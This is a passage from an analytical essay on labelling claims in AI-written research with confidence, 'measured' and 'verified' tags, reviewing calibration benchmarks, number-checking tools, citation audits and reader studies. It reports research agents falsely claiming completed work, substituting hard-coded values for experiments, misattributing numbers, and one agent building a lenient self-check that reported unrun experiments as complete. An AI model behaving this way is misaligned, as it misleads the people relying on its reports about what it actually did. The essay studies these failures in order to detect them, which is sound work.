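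Suppose each of five steps in an argument has a 90% chance of being right if the previous steps are. A model that rates each step separately will label all five 90%, but the chance that the whole argument holds is 59%. A reader who sees 90% beside the conclusion will probably take it as the chance that the conclusion is true.

A related problem is that errors can cluster. Suppose ten reports each contain ten claims, all labelled 90%. The labels are perfectly calibrated if every report contains one false claim, or if nine reports contain none and every claim in the tenth is false because it used the wrong dataset. Because calibration is an average over many claims, a reader can't use it to tell whether a particular report is the bad one. Trivia questions rarely raise this problem, since a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next.

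Another difference is who chooses the claims. In a quiz, someone else picks the questions, but in the biography audit the model chose which five facts to give about each person. It could stick to well-known ones, which may be one reason so many were true. A model asked for a report on an obscure topic has much less of that freedom.

Research agents also read sources before they write, and those sources can lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right. Pham and Tran tested Qwen on questions it had answered correctly without any supplied facts. When they supplied facts and made the crucial one false, a simple one-step version of the system was right only 8% of the time and wrong 72% of the time, usually because it copied the false fact. Its answers showed no doubt about the source, even though the model had the knowledge to question it.

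The same paper shows that calibration can fail on a new kind of text. Another trained component estimates the chance that each candidate answer is correct. With Llama, its calibration error was 0.05 on the kind of text it was trained on. On prose passages, most of which contained altered facts, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

### A research agent that labels its claims

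Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built a research agent that puts a confidence score after claims in its reports. The agent breaks a topic into smaller questions, and for each one it reasons, searches and reads, updating a score as evidence accumulates. The idea is that calibration is easier on short questions than on a long report.

The researchers tested calibration only on those questions. On a set of difficult search questions, the agent's calibration error was 0.34, which is large and only slightly better than the 0.36 of the next best system, Claude 4 Sonnet. They then scored full reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. None of these measures shows whether claims with high confidence scores were true more often than those with low scores. The paper concludes that the method significantly increases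 user trust, but its experiments didn't include any users. Greater trust would be a benefit only if the labels are accurate.

A sample report on three investors suggests that the labels need testing. Yuan and colleagues, who discuss the report, count scores above 6 as high confidence and scores below 4 as low. They give two examples of well-supported, high-confidence claims: that one investor held 63.33% of his portfolio in Apple, and that Warren Buffett looks for companies with lasting competitive advantages, as with Coca-Cola. But in the report, the Apple claim has a 6, the claim about Buffett's principle has a 5, and the details of the Coca-Cola investment have a 3. One score also often covers several facts. The 3 for Coca-Cola follows a passage with a purchase date, a price, a motive and a current share of the portfolio, so a reader can't tell which of these is doubtful. The introduction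 mentions some of the same investments with no score.

The meaning of the scores is also unclear. The agent's score is supposed to reflect how well the evidence supports a conclusion, which Yuan and colleagues distinguish from the probability that the answer is correct. But calibration error treats the score as that probability, an old confusion between analytic confidence and likelihood. *DualStake* avoids this confusion by training research agents to state separate figures for the evidence and the answer.

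### How much models have improved

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of improvement. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the fifteen models gave an answer and a probability that it was right.

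The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question.

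The Brier score rewards being right as well as knowing which answers are doubtful, so this impressive result doesn't quite mean that the models knew their limits as well as the volunteer did. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. If Gemini had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so knowing which answers were doubtful improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, and improved on that by 0.103. The volunteer seems to have been much better at spotting their own guesses, although one person is too few for a firm comparison.

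The progress is also uneven. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser, and one of Google's newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst at 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low (0.141). A large model that reasons first is therefore probably the better choice for labeling its own claims. The best models also tended to understate their chances of being right. On the unanswerable questions, they usually stated 25% but guessed right more often than that.

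None of this tests claims in a long text, but some researchers now train models directly to state their confidence in such claims. According to *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), this is difficult because training usually has a model write several versions of a text and rewards the better ones. Each version makes different claims, so the rewards mostly reflect which claims the model happened to make. The paper's solution is to keep the claims the same and change only the confidence attached to them, lowering it for false claims and raising it for true ones. The model then learns to prefer the corrected version.

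*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that training cut the calibration error of sentence-level confidence by about 40% and made it better at separating correct sentences from incorrect ones. Clinicians could use such labels to find the sentences most likely to be wrong. Even after training, confidence in single sentences was less well calibrated than confidence in whole reports. This kind of training also requires texts whose claims are already known to be true or false. Such texts are hardest to find for new research, where readers would benefit most from good labels.

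## What "measured" and "verified" certify in AI-written research

The third premise seems easier to meet for provenance and checking labels than for confidence labels. To use "measured" correctly, an AI only has to check whether its own records contain the measurement, not judge how likely it is to be right. But AI agents that write research papers often get this wrong, though the newer ones seldom do so by inventing numbers.

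### Real numbers from the wrong run

Suppose the tests of the database index left three results on disk. On the full table, the old index took 420 ms and the new one took 365 ms. The new index also took 310 ms on a small table used for a quick trial. An AI drafting the report uses the last figure and writes "[measured] The new index cut median query time from 420 to 310 ms." Anyone who searches the files will find the 310 ms, but it is a misattributed number, meaning that it came from a real run other than the one the text describes. The actual gain is 55 ms, half of what the sentence implies.

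Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. Each agent had to run the experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge found that 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check. In 85 of them, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed work.

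It is easy to conclude that the agents made up their results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested this by labelling 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six appeared nowhere. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. Some examples:

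| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

An AI could truthfully tag the first two "measured", since an experiment produced those figures. The tag is only useful if it also identifies the experiment. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, because some came from earlier literature and the agents may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

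Both people who labelled the numbers belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark. But the two labellers agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. When one of them relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may understate misattribution.

Outright invention was more common in some other collections of AI-written papers. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 claims from 144 such papers by reading the code and, where necessary, running it. The agent verified 50.0% of the claims, could not settle 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. "Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and what the code does or produces, so it includes honest bugs and miscopied results. But in the largest group, 16.8% of all claims, the experiment differed from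 its description, and in 45% of these cases the code replaced part of the experiment with simulated or hard-coded values.

One script, for example, added random noise to a success rate of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5%. A label linking this number to the script's output would give the correct source, even though nobody had measured any successes.

The rate of fabricated claims ranged from 53.6% for MLR-Agent, a fairly simple system from 2025, to 0.4% for FARS, the newest system in the study. In *Into the Unknown*, only two of the 135 submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones. These projects set different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but fabrication seems to become rarer as agents improve. Misattribution is harder to spot than fabrication because the number is real.

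### How a program can check the source of a number

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers. Result files contain so many values that almost any number matches one of them.

Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It uses no AI model and works as follows:

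1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with its context. For a number in prose, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. For one in a table, it is the row label, column header and caption.

2. It looks for values that round to the reported number in files that the experiments wrote, such as logs and tables of results. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also discards matches in bulk data.

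3. It scores each match by its overlap with the claim's context. The score is the number of words the two share, divided by the square root of the number of words in the claim's context times the number of different words in both together. The best match must score at least 0.12.

4. It repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence, and the checker doesn't certify the claim.

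One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a field called "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker left the claim uncertified. The human annotators agreed that the checker had found the right source for the first number but not for the second.

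The context score is the main safeguard against misattribution. Adding it to the plain search raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise that share further, but they cut the pass rate for deliberately false values from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they would matter more with an agent that invents numbers.

With both tests, the checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of the 85 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the excerpts the annotators had seen and asked it to judge each number. The table compares the methods on 129 claims not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

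| Method | Accepted | Traceable among accepted | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Claude agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude accepted far more traceable claims here than the checker did, and was right equally often when it accepted one. But it missed more errors across the whole labelled set, accepting 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. A "verified" tag is most reliable when Claude and the checker agree.

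The checker might not catch the error in the query passage. It skips whole numbers, so it would check the time only if the paper gave it as 0.310 seconds. Suppose the small-table result is in a field called "median_query_time" in a file called "new_index_small_table". The match would score about 0.72, counting only the words in the sentence itself. Unless a decoy scored as high, the checker would certify the wrong number, because it never looks up the full-table result. If the field were called "p50" and the file "trial3", the match would score zero, but a correct figure from a file with equally terse names would fail too. A reader who saw the label "[measured on the small table]" would notice the problem at once.

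### What "unverified" should mean

The checker certified only about 23% of all results in the papers. People could still trace most of the rest, with a weighted share of 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. Thirteen scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. For six, neighbouring results had equally suitable names, and for the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one. These misses aren't evidence against the claims, so a reader who took "unverified" to mean "false" would reject more sound results than unsound ones.

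The label still helps identify unsupported results. In the labelled sample, 46 of the 126 uncertified results (37%) were unsupported, compared with seven of the 85 certified ones (8%). Checking only the uncertified results would have found 46 of the 53 unsupported ones. An "unverified" label is therefore a good reason to check a claim early, but it doesn't justify rejecting the claim.

"Unverified" can mean that nobody has checked the claim, that someone tried but the evidence was incomplete, or that a thorough search found nothing to support it. Only the last counts against the claim. FabScore separates some of these cases by recording whether the code was missing or present but insufficient. A label could also give the reason in a few words, such as "[unverified: the log for this run is missing]".

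The number of claims a program can verify also depends on how the agent keeps its records. On average, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims both from GPT-5.6-Sol and from the other agents. But they drew about 40% of each submission's sample from certified claims, which would bring the two rates closer together anyway. Some of the gap may come from clearer file names.

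### Citations that lead to a real page

For a claim from the literature, "verified" can mean that the source exists, that it is on topic, or that it supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested all three in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They had 14 models write reports on research questions, and a program extracted each citation and the sentences it seemed to cover. The program then tested whether each link worked, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the stated facts.

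For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported the stated facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%. A reader who clicks a few links and finds working pages on the right topic may reasonably feel reassured, even though many of the cited details don't appear on those pages.

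More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools, and measured how often the cited page supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Throughout, over 92% of links worked and over 92% of pages were relevant. A long report with many sources can therefore look better researched while its citations support a smaller share of its claims.

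The scores for factual support may be too harsh. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to. Still, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) found similar citation accuracy, between 40% and 80%, across the systems it audited. Both studies tested models that are now several releases old.

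Dead links are a smaller problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were hallucinated and 5–18% didn't open.

Two errors from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, show why checking that a source exists is not enough. One report stated that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited a page from the authority that gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. Checking only whether the links work would catch the second error and miss the first, where the claim itself is false. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that a verified citation proves that a paper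 exists, but the reader still has to check whether it supports the sentence.

### Human checks can fail too

A person who reads the sources can make the same mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The specialists could choose the reports they felt most confident about, and they knew the task included hidden tests. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a finding stretched beyond its scope.

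The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, and 56 if they were right about all the sound claims. Most claims in ordinary reports contain no planted error, so the 39% error rate can't be assumed to apply there. But the result suggests that "verified by an expert" can be weak evidence when errors look plausible.

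The same specialists did much better when they had evidence to assess. In three further rounds, AI agents proposed verdicts with reasons, and the specialists accepted a change only if its reasons were stronger than the existing ones. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the specialists adopted a correct verdict on 32 claims they had originally got wrong, and rejected a wrong one on 19 they had got right. The agent persuaded them to drop a correct verdict on only four claims. A checking label that records the reasons would likewise let later readers assess an argument instead of starting again.

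### What a checking label has to name

These results suggest that "verified" means little on its own. To interpret it, a reader needs to know who checked the claim, when, and against what.

Who did the checking matters most when an agent checks its own work. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had checked too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two settings, but its script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but built it from the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A "verified complete" label would have been accurate only for the runs on the script's list.

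Checking research with a second AI helps, but the result depends on which AI is used. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. The agent with the best results ran on the same model as the original judge, but Claude ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference when they ran FabScore with two coding agents on the same 30 papers. Claude Code reported 144 fabrications, and human reviewers confirmed 142 of them. Codex reported 337, and reviewers confirmed 270. Claude Code rarely raised a false alarm, but it seems to have missed at least 128 real problems, unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for their main results, so some of the claims it "verified" are probably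 wrong.

The label should also name the evidence, and the right evidence depends on the kind of claim. In *ScientistOne*, a statement about a cited work has to match that work, a number has to match a recorded output, a description of a method has to match the code, and a conclusion has to follow from the claims beneath it. Someone can verify one of these without checking the others. For example, the 85.5% success rate matches the script's output, but the paper's definition of success doesn't match the script. Ideally readers would see a record of this evidence, but *ScientistOne* removes its inline evidence tags from the final paper.

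The date of a check matters because both the text and the evidence can change afterwards. A rerun may overwrite an experiment's log, a web page may disappear, or an editor may alter the sentence. DeepFact publishes its verdicts in numbered versions, so readers can tell which verdict was current when someone relied on it. In an ordinary document a date is probably enough, provided the labeller removes the tag when the sentence changes.

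A useful label for the query passage might be "[365 ms from run 7, full table; Priya compared it with the log on 3 December]". Anyone who tried to label 310 ms this way would have to name the small-table run and would probably notice the error.

### Claim-level auditability and its cost

Writing such a label for every claim by hand would take a long time. Rasheed and Banerjee propose that research agents record the evidence as they work, so that an independent reviewer can verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce. The agent would keep a graph linking each claim to the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning to passages in the sources. The graph would also show where one source contradicts another.

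They suggest four measures of how well this works and illustrate them with an invented report on whether AI models answer more accurately when they look up documents. The report has four sources and three claims. One version gives only the claims and citations, and the other also shows the reasoning and the conflicts between sources.

| Measure | Calculation | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
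|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts in the evidence that the report mentions | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | not given | not given |

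Separating coverage from soundness is valuable. The 310 ms claim has a complete path to a real file, so it would count towards coverage, but it should fail on soundness. However, someone or something has to judge whether each source supports each claim, and even Claude accepted 40% of the misattributed numbers. Contradiction transparency has a similar problem, because nobody can calculate the share of conflicts that a report mentions without first finding them all. For audit effort, Rasheed and Banerjee suggest automatically counting the steps and sources in the path instead of timing experts. But one step that leads to a 300-page report can take longer to check than five that lead to short log entries.

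The main practical objection to such graphs is that they add too much overhead and that ordinary logs are good enough. Rasheed and Banerjee reply that logs record what an agent did but not why it drew a conclusion. They also cite systems in which graphs reduced costs or improved results, and expect automated checks to take milliseconds per claim. Those systems used graphs to help an AI complete its tasks, so their results don't show that linking every claim to its evidence adds little overhead. An automated check may confirm in milliseconds that a link exists, but deciding whether a source supports a claim usually requires reading the source.

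DeepFact's AI verifier cost about $1.16 per claim and was right 83.4% of the time. When it checked related claims in groups of up to ten, it cost $0.21 per claim and was right 76.3% of the time. Checking a report with 200 claims would therefore cost about $232 individually or $42 in groups. Human checking is far more expensive. Experts spent over 400 hours on the 944 claims in the benchmark.

Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how many people will use the result. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that having an AI annotate every sentence someone reads would take about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) per hour of reading, which at the time cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. That is too much for most individual readers, but could easily be worthwhile for a document that has thousands of readers or informs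 an important decision.

The easiest improvement is for agents to insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that this would eliminate most of the misattribution they saw. An agent could still choose the wrong file, but the document would record which one it chose, so a reader could check the run's name in seconds. That leaves more time and money for checking whether sources support the most important claims.

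## What readers do when AI text carries labels

The fourth premise is that labels make readers warier of weak claims but not of sound ones.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with AI text. People answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). People who had no AI got 74.2% right. The group that saw hedges had less confidence in the hedged answers, but did about as well on the unhedged questions (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful with all the answers, which helps when the AI is wrong half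 the time.

### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a much larger scale. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one question to a chatbot and its answer. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or how much of a blood-pressure drug to take. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or a calculation that multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing.

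About 4,100 of the participants also saw whether the chatbot's confidence was high or low, shown as a short label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" with source icons. The rest saw only source icons or no indicator.

Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers with a high-confidence label averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence label averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so the label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

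Warren and colleagues assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so the labels could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The label had much the same effect on both. The experiment shows that labels influence readers, but not whether accurate labels would improve their judgement.

A rough calculation, which assumes the two effects add up, suggests that labeling every right answer "high" and every wrong one "low" would have widened the gap in ratings from about 0.15 to 0.3 points. Swapping the labels would have closed the gap. Even with perfect labels, people would have rated the wrong answers about 3.5, above the middle of the scale.

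Showing confidence as a percentage instead of in words made no significant difference to the label's effect. Someone who took "30%" literally should have thought the answer was probably wrong, but ratings of low-confidence answers averaged well above the midpoint. This may be partly because participants had little reason to study the label, since they were looking at a screenshot and didn't have to act on the answer.

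Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust in the chatbot, and the answer's correctness mattered far more than anything else. Trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen a low one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Part of the difference may arise because people who started with more trust had more trust to lose. Readers of a research document seldom find out right away whether a claim is correct, so their first impression is likely to last.

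Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight regular AI users, aged 16 to 29, about what a confidence label would mean to them. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct. One thought 100% would mean the answer was "accurate to what the source said". Another said if a chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so checking again would be unnecessary. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

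The last interpretation is the most worrying because readers mistake a confidence label for a sign that the claim was checked. A model may write "90%" without having looked anything up, and these readers will skip the check that the claim still needs. Other participants had a better use for the label. One said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself".

Readers can also become too confident when the label shows a model's real confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw only a model's answers were right 69.0% of the time and reported an average confidence of 77.7%. People who also saw the model's stated confidence were right 69.9% of the time, but their own confidence averaged 84.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points without the labels and about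 15 with them.

### Hedges on an AI partner's moves

A better test of the fourth premise would compare correctly placed labels with misplaced ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with a two-player puzzle. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI which block to place where. The AI can't see the target, but it sees 24 blocks, many of them similar. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one, and the person can't see the board.

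The 210 participants, all living in the UK, didn't play the game themselves. They read recorded exchanges between earlier players and GPT-4.1, and judged the AI's moves from the human player's side. For each move, they could accept it, ask the AI to change it, ask it to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

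| Version | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Message, description and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
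| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often described its piece vaguely or repeated the person's own words, which made it sound as if it understood.

Adding a description of the piece, about five words long, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, about half of the total improvement, and barely reduced acceptance of correct moves. The description gave people something to compare with their instruction without making the AI sound less confident. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can see the mistake without a hedge.

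Adding hedges to the descriptions cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. People then did about as well as those who could see the board, and still accepted 74% of the correct moves. But the researchers hedged only the moves they knew were wrong, and no real labeller has that knowledge.

The researchers therefore also tried hedges that an AI could place by itself. They asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the person meant, and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough. These hedges marked 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

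People followed these hedges anyway. They accepted 49% of the correct moves that the hedges marked, while people who saw only the description accepted 87%. For the marked wrong moves, the figures were 41% and 57%. Overall, people who saw the hedges accepted correct moves at a rate 10 points higher than wrong ones, less than half the gap among people who saw only the descriptions.

The evidence of harm is weaker than these figures suggest. The difference between 10 and 21.5 points was not statistically significant, and Poelitz and colleagues report the fall from 87% to 49% without a significance test. The evidence also comes from hedges that were nearly random. Models' confidence can match their accuracy much better than this on some tasks, and in the same puzzle GPT-5.5's uncertainty was a somewhat better guide to its errors than GPT-4.1's. The experiment does clearly show that targeted hedges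 worked better than poorly targeted ones, although both made the AI sound about equally unsure.

### From puzzles to documents

Labels on puzzle moves probably look more useful than they would be in a report. The participants knew which piece they wanted, so a precise description let them spot many errors immediately. Someone reading that median query time fell to 310 ms doesn't know the right figure. The nearest equivalent in a report is a label that names something the reader can judge, such as "[measured on the small table]". This helps readers who know they care about the full table, but most claims in a report on an unfamiliar subject offer no such comparison.

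Errors were also far more common in the puzzle than in most documents. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and a labeller hedges half of them roughly at random. The labeller would hedge about 45 true claims and five false ones. If readers reacted as the participants did, the hedges would mostly lower their trust in true claims. Hedging the right claims therefore matters even more in a document that is largely correct.

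The participants also had to say, for each move they judged, how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to be right. These questions draw attention to hedges. Nobody asks readers of a report such questions after each sentence, and earlier experiments on statistics in the news suggest that people easily skim past words like "estimated".

People followed the hedges on correct moves as well as wrong ones, and this result seems likely to carry over. A random label also influenced Warren's participants, and the tasks have little else in common, so the habit is probably general. Readers usually can't tell a good label from a bad one, and they give both some weight.

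### Tracing an AI's claims to papers

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to research writing. They gave each of 26 NASA researchers and engineers two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants had to check and improve the drafts, and could consult the papers and ask a chatbot questions about them.

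For one draft, participants used the chatbot with PaperTrail, a system that splits each answer into claims and matches them with claims in the papers. It shows which claims in the answer have support, which don't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. For the other draft, they used a more ordinary interface, where they could click on a sentence to see the source passage. PaperTrail also put considerably more on the screen, so the comparison tests layout as much as labels.

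| Measure | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity between the draft and the edited text (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by about half a point, but people did not edit more than before. Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant.

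The similarity score counts how many words a person added, deleted or replaced, divides this by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. It ignores common words such as "the" and treats forms like "optimize" and "optimized" as the same word. A score of 1 means that nothing of substance changed. On average, then, people changed about a quarter of the content with either interface, although some left the draft unchanged.

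### Why lower trust did not lead to more editing

The participants mostly blamed time pressure. They had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the system took around 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one admitted to having "depended on the AI more" because of it. The limit is a good explanation for why people edited less than they wanted to, but it is less clear why it would cancel the effect of PaperTrail in particular, since it applied to both interfaces. Reading the extra information may have used up the time people needed to act on it.

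Clutter is another possible cause. Participants found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen. But they rated the workload almost the same for both interfaces, so the evidence that PaperTrail overloaded them is mixed. Usability ratings may also be lower partly because readers see the problems in the text. Whether readers like a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the puzzle study, people who saw the original messages rated the interaction smoothest (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw well-targeted hedges), although they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones.

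The sample was also small. A paired comparison with 26 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase in editing, though it measured a slight decrease. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, because they rushed, typed gibberish or said that slow responses had kept them from engaging. Those who remained were probably more diligent than average, which makes it more surprising that their lower trust had no detectable effect on their edits.

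But the result is limited evidence about the effect of labels, because PaperTrail labelled the chatbot's answers and not the separate draft that participants edited. A participant who saw an unsupported claim in an answer still had to work out whether the draft relied on it. Labels in the draft itself might have had more effect.

The similarity score is also a poor measure of good editing. Suppose a 300-word draft contains one false sentence of 15 words. A reader who uses the labels perfectly deletes that sentence, leaves the rest, and scores about 0.95. Someone who rewrites half the draft for style but keeps the false claim scores about 0.5, and so appears to rely on the AI much less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so nobody knows whether PaperTrail's users removed more errors. They also note that some people may have left sentences alone because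 they trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems.

One finding hints that the labels changed how people edited. Participants who trusted the AI more also kept more of its text when they had ordinary sources (a correlation of 0.57), but this correlation was only 0.06 with PaperTrail. Perhaps the labels worked as intended, and people edited in response to particular claims instead of a general feeling about the AI. But the interface may equally have distracted them, and 26 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

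PaperTrail therefore gives good evidence that claim-level information can make experts more sceptical, and weak evidence about whether their scepticism improves the text.

### Whether labels lead readers to check

The case for labels assumes that readers will spend their checking time on the weak claims. Self-reports aren't a reliable way to test this. In Warren's survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, about 95% said they verified its answers some of the time. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of the answers, depending on the group, but they clicked on a link for only 31–35%. One participant said it was good enough if a link's title agreed with the AI. When the AI hedged with "I'm not sure", more people reported doing their own web search (34% versus 23%), but they didn't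 click on the AI's links any more often.

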